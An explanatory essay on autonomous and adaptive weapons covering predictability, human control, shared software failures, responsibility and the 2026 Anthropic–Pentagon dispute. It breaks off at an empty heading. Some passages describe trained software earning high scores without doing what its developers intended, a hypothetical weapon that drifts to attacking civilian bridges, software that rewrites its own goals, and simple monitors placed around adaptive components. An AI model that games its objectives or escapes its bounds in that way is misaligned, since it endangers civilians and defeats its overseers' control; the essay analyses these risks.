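# Autonomous and evolutionary software in weapons: predictability and human control

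## What remote piloting, autonomy and evolutionary software are

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that people fly over a data link, deciding each attack themselves. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) lists as examples missiles that home in on radar emissions and short-range systems that shoot down incoming missiles. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, but have not yet agreed on rules specific to them.

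A weapon's appearance is a poor guide to which kind it is. Judging whether people control a weapon requires knowing who or what decides each attack, and whether that can change after the weapon is approved. The second question has become harder to answer because software is now often produced by training or automated search rather than written by a programmer, and because an update can change how a weapon behaves without changing its airframe or warhead.

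### One strike, two weapons

Take an invented case. A force wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar on a hill outside a town.

A remotely piloted drone sent to attack a radar may fly itself to the area while its crew watches. A person looks at the picture its camera sends over the data link and decides whether the object on the hill is the radar or a telephone mast. Someone also checks who is nearby, judges whether the likely harm to them is acceptable, chooses the moment and releases the weapon. If a bus stops beside the radar just before release, the crew can wait for it to leave. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), classes such armed drones under "shared control": the machine may handle flight and navigation, while a person directly, though remotely, controls the selection and attack of targets.

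Now the force sends a Harpy instead. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how such weapons attack radars. People choose the area and the category of target in advance. The weapon flies there by satellite coordinates or a pre-programmed route, switches on a seeker that searches for radar signals, and attacks a source that matches the category. It may rank several radars by rules that people loaded before launch, and attack a lower-ranked one if the preferred kind is missing. The original Harpy has only this autonomous mode, but later models also have one in which an operator watches and can call off the dive until a few seconds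 before impact.

People still make decisions in this second strike, but earlier and in more general terms. Before launch, they decide that radars of a certain type are fair targets. They also judge the danger to civilians, but for a whole search area and for as long as the weapon can stay up (nine hours for the later Harpy NG), whereas the drone's crew judged it for one hilltop at one moment. The weapon itself identifies a particular object as an enemy radar by matching its signal to a stored signature. Nobody picks the moment of attack or sees the bus. As the ICRC points out, the user does not know which radar the weapon will attack, where or when, or whether civilians are near it.

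A weapon is not autonomous in this sense just because it strikes long after launch. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, but if a person chose the specific target before launch, the missile only carries out that choice. Most guided munitions work this way, so Boulanin and Verbruggen treat their autonomy as a means of executing an attack rather than selecting a target.

The name of a weapon also doesn't show whether a person controlled it in a given attack. The Harop, a successor of the Harpy, can run autonomously or with a person "in the loop", meaning that the system needs human input before it completes its task. (A person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene; with a person "out of the loop", the machine runs alone.) In April 2016 Azerbaijan's forces used the Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, with a person in the loop, according to reports collected by Boulanin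 and Verbruggen. An outsider could hardly have told this from the wreckage. The Turkish broadcaster A News said in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people took part in an individual attack.

### Where the software comes from

The oldest method is to write fixed rules. A programmer states a condition and an action, and the machine carries out the action whenever the condition holds. Boulanin and Verbruggen's simplest example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it lies between two values. An air-defence system may fire if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain path. Another programmer can read such rules and predict the output for a given input. Many autonomous weapons still run on them. Wood points out that most autonomous weapons in use contain little or no artificial intelligence, though he adds that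 this is changing quickly.

In machine learning, developers give software examples instead of writing rules for it. To make software that recognises tanks, they show it many pictures labelled "tank" or "not a tank", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the software until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The resulting software works, more or less, but nobody can read its numbers as a rule. It can also make mistakes very unlike a person's. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which software labelled a picture of a lion as a library after researchers had altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice.

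Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software tries actions, usually in a simulation, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. It does not use labelled examples. Developers choose the reward and have some influence over the simulated surroundings, but they do not choose the method the software finds.

An evolutionary algorithm also works from a score, but it compares whole candidates with one another. Suppose engineers want a drone to fly home on as little battery as possible, and its autopilot has thirty adjustable settings. The loop runs like this:

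1. Variation: the program generates two hundred different combinations of the settings.
2. Scoring: a simulator flies each combination home and records the charge left on landing. This score is the fitness function.
3. Selection: the program keeps the best forty and throws the rest away.
4. Repetition: it makes new candidates by copying the survivors with small random changes, or by mixing the settings of two of them, and returns to scoring.

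After a few hundred rounds, the best candidate will probably score much higher than any in the first batch, and no engineer will have chosen any of its thirty values. But engineers chose the score and built the simulator, and the search selects candidates only by how they score in that simulator. If the simulator leaves out buildings, the search may select a route home that runs through one.

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search work differently, and engineers sometimes combine them. They pose much the same difficulty for anyone assessing a weapon, because in both cases people define success and the procedure produces the behaviour. The ICRC warns that reinforcement learning often finds solutions its developers did not foresee, and there is no obvious reason why evolutionary search would not do the same.

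### Two meanings of "evolutionary"

In the battery example, engineers run the search, pick a winner, test it and install it before the drone leaves the workshop. The software is then frozen, meaning that its learned settings stay the same until people install a new version. Such a weapon uses software produced by evolution, but that software does not evolve in the field.

People also call a weapon "evolutionary" if it keeps changing through its own experience in use. This learning in use, which the technical literature calls online or in situ learning, need not involve an evolutionary algorithm. For example, a recogniser trained on labelled pictures is evolutionary in this second sense, but not the first, if it keeps adjusting to what its camera records on patrol.

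Tests are a better guide to software that is frozen before use than to software that keeps learning. Testers may not understand frozen software, and may miss the situation in which it goes wrong, but they have tested the same software that will be used. If the software learns in use, a weapon may differ by the third month of a war from the one that was tested. The ICRC reports that civilian developers usually stop training before deployment, because combining training and use leads to more errors and failures. It cites a chatbot that kept learning from the public and soon voiced extremist views. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that a weapon system may learn something people never intended unless they freeze its learning algorithm at the end of training. Even Wood, who is fairly relaxed about software that nobody can fully explain, leaves learning in use out of his argument because he thinks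 it can bring much deeper kinds of unpredictability.

An adaptive weapon is an autonomous weapon whose targeting or tactical software can change after approval. The change may come from learning in use or from a new version that people install, and it may be anything from a corrected typing error to a retrained recogniser. Confusingly, engineers often also call a system adaptive when it only responds to its surroundings, as a robot does when it steers around a rock. Software can do this without changing, because different inputs produce different outputs.

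### Autonomy and adaptation are separate properties

The Harpy belongs to the first generation of loitering weapons, from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces had attacked air defences with great success. The Harpy selects and attacks its own targets, so it is autonomous by any of the usual definitions. But it searches for radar signals by rules that people set beforehand, and those rules do not change during flight.

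A weapon's software can also learn without the weapon being autonomous. A remotely piloted drone might have a program that draws boxes around suspected military vehicles on the pilot's screen and retrains itself on the footage from each flight. A person decides every attack, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon or, on the definition above, an adaptive one. But its software still learns, and may box different things in March than it did in January. Recognition software that assists human operators is common. The 2017 survey found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. By the ICRC's count, 49 of them met its definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to help a person decide.

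A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a claim about a weapon's autonomy whether its software adapts, or vice versa. However, a single update could change the answers to both questions. The ICRC observes that today's remotely controlled weapons could become autonomous with only a software upgrade.

### Predictability, understandability and human control

Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do in given circumstances. Understandability is how well people can explain why it did what it did. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes both as widely considered vital. Having one does not guarantee the other.

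Wood's counterexample is a combat dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time can predict its behavior very well, including when it will misbehave. The handler can probably do this better than an animal psychologist who knows far more about why dogs act as they do. The example shows that people can predict a system they are familiar with even if they cannot explain it, and that a system may be predictable to one person but not to another. It does not show how any particular software will behave.

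A machine's behaviour can also be easy to explain but impossible to predict. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, so that it doesn't keep bumping into the same chair leg. Designers rarely allow this kind of randomness in systems whose failure could kill, including weapons.

Predictability has a narrow and a broad sense, and disputes about autonomous weapons often depend on which one the speaker means. The ICRC illustrates both with the anti-personnel landmine. A mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense because a known weight sets it off, but the broad sense concerns what will happen once it is laid, and that is highly unpredictable because nobody knows who will step on it or when. Reliability is a separate measure of how often a system fails, and even a mine that never fails is unpredictable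 in the broad sense. On this view, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, and one that uses machine learning may be unpredictable in the narrow sense too.

Wood thinks the broad sense is too demanding. He discusses Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know what it will do because they do not know what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier sent into them. He argues that the standard should be whether people can say how the system will respond to the various things it might meet. That seems right for a test officer, who can present a weapon with inputs and record the outputs. A commander needs to know more, because the people in the search area will suffer the actual outcome. A weapon may respond to a radar signal exactly as expected and still endanger a school next to the radar.

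Human control is people's ability to foresee, limit and stop a weapon's effects, and to answer for them. The drone crew in the invented strike has all of these abilities until it releases the weapon. Whoever launches the Harpy can foresee its effects only in general terms. That person can limit them by setting the weapon's operating limits, which are the targets, area, duration, conditions and number of attacks it is approved for. But the Harpy has no supervised mode that would let the person call off a particular dive. Control over an autonomous weapon therefore depends heavily on what people do when they design and activate it, and on how well they can predict what it will do afterwards.

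International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. It already applies to autonomous weapons, whatever rules states may later add. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to carry out a legal review of new or modified weapons to check whether they can be used lawfully. Under these rules a commander must judge an attack before it happens, and the ICRC argues that this will be difficult for anyone who cannot foresee what activating the weapon will lead to.

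How much the commander must also understand is still in dispute. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a military lawyer's list of open problems, begins with whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Article 36, an advocacy group named after the treaty provision, wants a ban on systems that their operators cannot effectively understand. Wood holds that the people who use a weapon mostly need to predict what it will do, and that explanations are mainly useful to the people who design and repair it. Wood and Article 36 are closer than they sound. Article 36 wants commanders, who need not be programmers, to know what will fall within the weapon's target profile, including things it was never meant to hit, and a good handler in Wood's sense would know that too. But handlers get their knowledge from long experience with one particular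 system, and an update may change the system enough that this knowledge no longer applies.

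## Comparing an adaptive weapon with a remotely piloted drone

Replacing a remotely piloted drone with an adaptive weapon changes two things. People no longer approve each strike, and the software that picks the targets may have changed since people approved it. These problems need different remedies, though published warnings often treat them as one. The Harpy also strikes without a person approving each target, but its rules are fixed. Any objection that also applies to the Harpy is therefore an objection to autonomy, and freezing the software will not resolve it.

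### How the alarm developed

In *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney argued that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn from experience, because if designers could, they would program the robot that way and skip the learning. The study also described evolutionary algorithms, mainly as a possible way to breed robots that behave morally. But the fitness function would have to measure which candidate is "most moral", and they thought that was hard to define without circularity. They still considered it acceptable to deploy autonomous robots as soon as extensive testing indicated that the robots' mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

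In *In the Loop?*, an essay on the themes of his book *Wired for War*, Singer (2009) worried more about people gradually losing their role in the decision. To save on personnel, one operator has to supervise several robots, although researchers had found that handling two drones instead of one cut performance by half on average. An enemy can jam the data link, and some attacks come too fast for a person to respond. Each of these problems gives armed forces a sensible reason to make an exception to the rule that a person always decides, and Singer saw the exceptions as a slippery slope. He also quoted the psychologist Robert Epstein, who thought armed forces would want a robot that learns but not one that is too creative, and doubted that anyone could limit a really capable one.

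Singer's occasional remarks about evolutionary software support few conclusions. TechRadar's *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'* quotes him as saying that such software already rewrites itself, but he was discussing the plot of the *Terminator* films, and the remark is almost useless to a weapons reviewer.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, set aside legal and moral questions and asked how much harm a weapon could do before a person stopped it, which he called its damage potential. This depends on the weapon's task and surroundings, its ammunition, reach and speed, and the time between a failure and its correction. He assumed for the sake of argument that the weapon works properly most of the time. In his view, complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but nobody can verify how they will behave under all of them.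 He thought it a common misunderstanding to call them simply "unpredictable". Learning plays a small part in his argument. He took it as obvious that learning or evolutionary systems can surprise people, and spent more effort on showing that ordinary rule-based software can too.

Adaptation is more central to *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a short paper aimed at the United Nations talks. Colijn and Podar warn that self-adaptive weapons may alter their own operating parameters beyond what people can monitor or control. They also list ways software can earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and conclude that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons at all. This claim is much stronger than Scharre's, but they offer less support for it, with no new data and mostly invented examples. In one, a weapon learns during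 a conflict to attack enemy logistics, and over time moves on to civilian bridges and power plants. Researchers have seen trained software do unintended things, so the scenario is not absurd, but it does not show how likely such a failure is in a tested weapon confined to a small area.

### Nobody approves the individual strike

Scharre makes this argument by comparing four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that all four use the same seeker and targeting software, and that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

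| Weapon | What a person approves | What can go wrong before a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | An attack on one known or likely radar | One wrong target, close to the intended one, in a flight of about four and a half minutes |
| Harpy | A search for radars over a wide area | One wrong target per weapon, anywhere in that area, for more than two and a half hours |
| Radar-hunting drone whose operator approves each target | Each attack, using data the drone sends back | One stray missile, after which the operator can refuse further attacks |
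| Radar-hunting drone that needs no approval | A patrol | One wrong target after another until the ammunition runs out |

Approval lets a person use knowledge that the weapon lacks, such as that a particular radar is in a town. It also lets a person prevent a second mistake after seeing the first. Scharre emphasises this second benefit most, and his main military evidence is the Patriot, an American air-defence system.

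During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, a little over a week later, a US Navy F/A-18. In the first case, the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile and the operator accepted the classification. In the second, the operator responded to a false missile track by bringing the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that in its current mode it would then fire by itself. An order to keep the batteries on standby after the first loss did not prevent the second. But people did halt the system after each shootdown, and Scharre thinks that a Patriot nobody could stop could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. Nobody built such a weapon, so this is a guess, but it is a reasonable one because Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly planes in training.

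One reply is that human approval often provides less control than it seems to. Singer's example is the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis air-defence system was in the mode that gave it the least autonomy. On Singer's account, the system showed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like a fighter. None of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged this or used their veto, although the hard data pointed to a civilian plane.

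A defender of human control would find it harder to blame a computer for the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 than for the *Vincennes* case. In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, US personnel followed a white car by drone for about eight hours, decided that its driver was preparing a bomb attack, and fired a missile at it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted on 17 September that it had been a mistake. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but found no violation of the law.

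The people who made this mistake in Kabul had live video and hours to watch, which is roughly what advocates of human control ask for. The strike therefore shows that human approval is not enough to protect civilians, but not that an autonomous weapon would have done better. If developers had trained its software to recognise the same supposed signs of a bomber, it might have attacked the same car. A fair comparison would also require knowing how often drone crews make such mistakes, which cannot be estimated from a single strike.

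Lin and colleagues accept that the laws of war generally seem to demand "eyes on target", but suggest that these need not be human eyes. A target-recognition program is arguably a proxy for human eyes if engineers have tested it well enough. They also ask why the program should have to be perfectly accurate when nobody demands that of soldiers.

This may work for the narrow task of telling a radar from a telephone mast, but it works less well for deciding whether to attack the radar while a bus is beside it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about minimising harm to civilians does not specify how many deaths are too many, and that a robot may need a number.

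Remote control depends on a data link, a weakness that autonomy avoids. Lin and colleagues mention drone crashes, from Sri Lanka to the US border, that investigators and reporters blamed on communication failures and errors. Singer describes the link as the part of the loop that an enemy will try to cut. These are good reasons for armed forces to want autonomy, but they don't make an autonomous weapon easier to control. A piloted drone that loses its link may crash or fail to attack, which mostly hurts its owner, whereas an autonomous weapon that loses its link can keep attacking with nobody able to call it off.

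### Past behaviour is a weaker guide once the software changes

After a software update, a handler's past experience with a weapon may no longer be a reliable guide to how it will behave. Of the usual arguments, this is the only one that does not apply to the Harpy.

A developer who cannot write rules for recognising a tank may still be able to say, after enough tests, that a trained recogniser will find nineteen tanks out of twenty in daylight. Lin and colleagues are therefore too quick to argue that designers would not need learning if they could predict its result. Learning makes the recogniser's method hard to foresee, and the developer cannot say which tank it will miss, but testers can still measure its performance. The main problem with an adaptive weapon is that this measurement goes out of date, perhaps without anyone noticing.

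The best argument against freezing a weapon's software is that measurements of its performance go out of date anyway. Colijn and Podar, who are critical of these weapons, explain that a model becomes less accurate when the conditions it is used in no longer resemble its training data. In a long war, the surroundings change and armies may change their uniforms. Unchanged software can therefore become more dangerous, and retraining may fix this. Anyone who insists on frozen software must also explain what should happen when conditions change, for example when the enemy repaints its trucks.

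These kinds of change differ in what people can know about them. When people install a new version, they know the date of the change, and a careful force can keep the weapon grounded until it has tested that version. When the software stays the same but the conditions around it change, there may be no clear date, but the test officer can still try the same program on new examples. Learning in use is worse than either, because the program and its surroundings may both be changing without anyone having decided that they should.

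The people operating a drone also change, as crews get tired and new ones replace them. Lin and colleagues cite surveys of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily. They think robots could do better because robots feel no fear or anger. But this compares robots with infantry. Drone crews sit far from danger, so a robot's advantage in calmness over them should be much smaller.

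### One error is shared by every copy

Scharre observes that different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. One person's mistake can kill many, but thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas identical weapons can. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers knew about the date line but had not found out how crossing it would affect the software.

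Software errors are probably unavoidable in large programs. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code for some rigorously tested software. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at that low rate it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but every F-35 running the same software version would have the same ones.

Whether errors are shared matters because independent errors rarely occur together in large numbers. Suppose each of a hundred drone crews makes one decision per round and errs independently 1% of the time. On average, there is one error per round. The chance of exactly *k* errors is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* crews out of a hundred. Summing from *k* = 10 to *k* = 100 gives about 0.000000076, so ten or more crews will err in the same round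 about once in 13 million rounds.

Suppose the crews are replaced with a hundred copies of one program that fails in 1% of conditions, and all the copies meet the same conditions in each round. All hundred copies then fail together in one round out of a hundred, and none fail in the other 99. The average is still one error per round, so a test report that gives only an average error rate would show the same result for the crews and the copies.

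Assuming that all the copies meet the same conditions is a bit unfair. They might be spread over ten areas, with ten copies in each and conditions that vary independently between areas.

| | 100 independent crews | 100 copies in the same conditions | 100 copies in ten separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors per round | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds with no error | 37 in 100 | 99 in 100 | 90 in 100 |
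| Rounds with ten or more errors | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 |
| Rounds in which all 100 err | Practically never | 1 in 100 | Practically never |

Spreading the weapons out almost removes the risk that they all fail at once, but makes a failure of ten more common. The problem remains even if the software is better than the crews. If it fails in only 0.1% of conditions, it makes a tenth as many errors as the crews on average, but all the copies in one place will still fail together once in a thousand rounds. Whether the software is the better choice depends on how much worse a hundred wrong attacks at once would be than a hundred spread over several years. If a hundred at once could start a war, the software is probably the worse choice. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, but he remains worried because many copies could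 fail together.

Real crews are not independent either, since they go through the same training and rely on the same intelligence. After the first Patriot shoot-down, according to Scharre, an Army investigation criticised a whole community of operators for "trusting the system without question", and eighteen people on the *Vincennes* went along with one wrong label. Crews may also use the same recognition software and so see the same false boxes on their screens. Crews can therefore make the same mistakes, but probably not as uniformly as copies of the same software, because each crew still has its own chance to notice that something looks wrong.

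When weapons share software, engineers who find an error can correct it in every copy, which is much faster than retraining a hundred drone crews. But the same update can also give every weapon a new error on the same day. If the weapons instead learn separately in use, they will gradually come to differ. They will then be less likely to share errors, but testing one will be a less reliable guide to how the others behave.

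### Responsibility is harder to assign

Lin and colleagues list who could be blamed if an autonomous robot kills the wrong people: the designers, the manufacturer, the procurement officer, the supervisor, the field commander, the president and the robot itself. In an interview with Washingtonian (2009), Singer asked whether the commander or the programmer should be blamed and said people were at a complete loss to answer. He also recalled a Pentagon scientist who saw no legal or ethical problem with arming robots unless one repeatedly killed the wrong people, and thought even that would be "just a product-recall issue".

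The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Lin and colleagues cite, argued in 2007 that it is unfair to blame commanders or programmers for choices they could neither control nor foresee, and that blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it. He concluded that it is wrong to use the weapon if no one can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

An army can reply by simply deciding who is responsible. Lin and colleagues suggest that it could make the commanding officer ultimately responsible, and Scharre assumes that whoever uses an autonomous weapon must first make sure the attack is lawful. Armed forces treat many other dangerous things the same way, even though the commander does not understand their inner workings. Lin and colleagues worry that this approach may be too simple. If poor testing let a design fault through, for example, the manufacturer or the procurement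 officer may deserve the blame instead.

The user of a Harpy loitering munition knows the rules by which it selects targets, so it seems fair to hold the user responsible for sending it somewhere unsuitable. Responsibility is harder to assign for an adaptive weapon. The commander may have learned how the weapon behaves from an earlier version, while one team chose the reward used to train the new version and another approved its release. With good records, an investigator could still work out who made which decision. But if the weapon changed by learning in use, the only decision to find may be the original one to let it learn.

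In the Kabul case, remote piloting made it easier to find out who had decided what, because investigators could identify the people involved and ask them what they had seen and why they fired. But the Pentagon announced in December 2021 that it would punish none of them, so critics of adaptive weapons should not assume that remote piloting ensures punishment for mistakes. Remote piloting still has an advantage, because an armed force that knows how a mistake happened has some chance of not repeating it.

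### Whether predictability is the right standard

Most of these arguments rest on the premise that people should be able to predict what a weapon will do. The ICRC goes further and wants states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. There are reasons to think that unpredictability is the wrong criterion for prohibiting them.

Lin and colleagues call unpredictability a major source of worry, but their test for deployment is whether the robot makes worse mistakes than soldiers do. By that test, an unpredictable weapon that spares civilians is better than a predictable one that kills them. Scharre adds that autonomy is meant to involve some unpredictability. Nobody can say in advance exactly when a self-driving car must brake, and people build such cars because the software can respond to what happens on the road.

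Predictability can also help an enemy. If an enemy can work out how a weapon will react, such as what makes a Harpy dive, it can provoke the reaction it wants. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking and compares it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market by exploiting automated trading. The causes of the crash are still disputed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

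These objections work against a demand to predict everything, but not against a more modest demand. Scharre says that control requires people to know the conditions under which a system will fail, so that they can avoid using it there, and to be able to correct it if it fails anyway. A commander who knows that a weapon's recogniser is bad in fog can keep the weapon on the ground in fog, even without being able to predict its flight path. The commander can't make that decision from an average error rate, even one lower than a human crew's. An update may also make the weapon fail in snow instead of fog without changing its average error rate.

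### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public dispute in early 2026 tested some of these positions. In February, the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would not drop two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

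In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that take people out of the loop entirely (Amodei, 2026). He added that such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day, and that they need guardrails that do not yet exist. But he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and said that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. Deseret News (2026) later quoted him as saying, "We are not categorically against fully autonomous weapons."

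The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", and Anthropic was refusing to provide AI for such weapons. The Dallas Express quoted this wording from the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported only that the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, which leaves out the important qualification "without human involvement". People are involved in launching a Harpy, and they choose where it will search, so Parnell's words seem to leave room for weapons that select their own targets after someone launches them.

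On paper, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limit, and less about whether to build such weapons now. Parnell demanded access for all lawful purposes by 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February, and said the Pentagon would otherwise end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply chain risk (ARY News, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) and other outlets that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either exception. Hours before the deadline, it had still not accepted the Pentagon's "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally.

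By 4 March, Deseret News was reporting that Anthropic had lost its contract. By Amodei's own account, the company had offered to develop prototypes with the Pentagon in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning.

Amodei's objection is mostly about reliability, so it would be much weaker if the models improved enough. It also applies only to general-purpose AI models. The Harpy does not need one to match a radar signal to a stored signature, and nothing he wrote shows that it does this badly. Neither side said much about adaptation, which mattered because AI companies often replace their models. A military that built a weapon around one of these models and kept installing new versions would have an adaptive weapon, even if it had not intended to acquire one.

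## Finding out what can change after approval

A force can find out whether a weapon is adaptive by checking each of its software components and recording what can still change. British policy more or less assumes that somebody does this. According to RTAU's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a post by a government technology unit, the people responsible for a military AI system must guard against unexpected harm both when they introduce it and as it learns, changes or moves to a new use.

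### Four questions about each component

A reviewer needs to know what can change in each component, when it can change, who decides, and whether people can reverse it. For an invented loitering weapon, the answers might look like this:

| Component | What can change | When | Who decides | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Maps and routes | Between missions | Ground crew | Yes, by reloading the old files |
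| Flight control | Settings that compensate for damage | During a mission | The software, within bounds | Yes, they reset after landing |
| Recognition | The trained recogniser | Between missions | The supplier retrains it and a test officer approves it | Yes, if someone kept the old version |
| Target priorities | The order in which it prefers targets | Before launch | Mission planner | Yes |
| Tactics | Direction and timing of approach | After every flight | The software, with nobody's approval | Only by discarding everything it has learned |
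| Mission limits | Area, duration and number of attacks | Before launch | Commander | Yes, until launch |

Most parts of this weapon change only when people change them, but its tactics change after each flight without anyone's approval. A reviewer who looked only at recognition would have missed that. Boulanin and Verbruggen found autonomous functions in five areas of military systems: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and health management. An inventory should cover all five. For example, a link that lets one weapon send another a list of suspected targets belongs to interoperability, but it can change what the second weapon attacks.

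Asking whether a weapon "learns" is a poor substitute for these questions. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote that a machine learns whenever it changes its structure, program or data in a way that should improve its future performance. He added that calling some of these changes learning does not make them easier to understand, and gave the example of adding a record to a database. A supplier could therefore honestly say that a radar-hunting weapon does not learn, even though a ground crew can add a signature to its library in a few minutes, after which it will attack a new class of objects.

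Reversing a change also requires a saved copy of the old software. The US Department of Defense warns in its manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems that several training runs on the same data may produce different models (DoD, 2024). A supplier who has deleted the old recogniser may therefore be unable to recreate it by repeating the training. Even with a copy, restoring the old version doesn't undo any harm the new one has already done, such as injuring people by attacking the wrong vehicle.

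### A scale of change

The possible answers run from software that never changes to software that can change its own purpose.

| Grade | What happens after approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frozen software | Nothing changes | A seeker keeps the same list of radar signatures for its whole life |
| 2. New version installed by people | People choose, test and load a replacement | The supplier retrains a recogniser after the enemy repaints its trucks |
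| 3. Automatic retraining that a person approves | A computer produces a new version, and a person accepts or rejects it | A ground station retrains the recogniser overnight on the day's footage, and an officer decides in the morning |
| 4. Adjustment within fixed bounds during a mission | The software moves certain settings between limits that people set | A recogniser demands more certainty in haze, but can never go below a set minimum |
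| 5. Unbounded learning in use | The software adjusts its learned settings with no fixed limit | A recogniser keeps adapting to whatever its camera records on patrol |
| 6. Software that rewrites its own code or goals | The software changes its own instructions, or what counts as success | A planner writes itself new attack routines, or changes the score it tries to raise |

The scale ranks changes by how little people decide about them, which is not quite the same as ranking them by danger. A new version can replace an entire recogniser, while adjustment in flight may change one number slightly. But a new version is a fixed program that the test officer can examine. Armed forces in current wars also seem to make most of their changes by installing new versions.

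Automatic retraining also gives the test officer a fixed program to approve, but perhaps a new one every morning. If the officer sees only an average score and has ten minutes, the approval may be as weak a check as that of the Patriot operators who trusted their system without question. It may also be unclear whether a retrained model needs any higher approval. Before the Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed how senior review should handle retrained models among four issues that the new version had to settle.

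Fixed bounds help only if testers have examined what the weapon does within them. Suppose the software can adjust five settings with ten positions each. That gives 100,000 combinations, so testers will probably try the extremes and a sample of the rest. This may be enough if the settings have simple effects, but it is of little use if the software can also move the bounds.

Unbounded learning makes a weapon much harder to predict. If software can rewrite its goals, testers may even lose the standard they judged it by. China lists "evolution" as one characteristic of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, meaning that the weapon's learning extends its abilities beyond what people expected. Under the DoD manual, testers are to describe the new behaviour that emerges as a system learns from the data it works with. However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures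 for them mature, and a developer might well choose those methods for learning tactics.

Engineers can put a simple, fixed program around a component that changes. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), recommends safety monitors built with traditional techniques for this purpose, and would prefer early AI components to stay fixed once trained. A monitor can easily check a clock, a map position or a count of attacks. Under DoD policy, an autonomous weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator. But a simple monitor can't check whether the vehicle ahead is a bus, because it would need a recogniser of its own. It can therefore hold an adaptive recogniser to limits on time, area and number of attacks, but the recogniser may still pick the wrong target within them.

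### Adaptive flight control is a different matter

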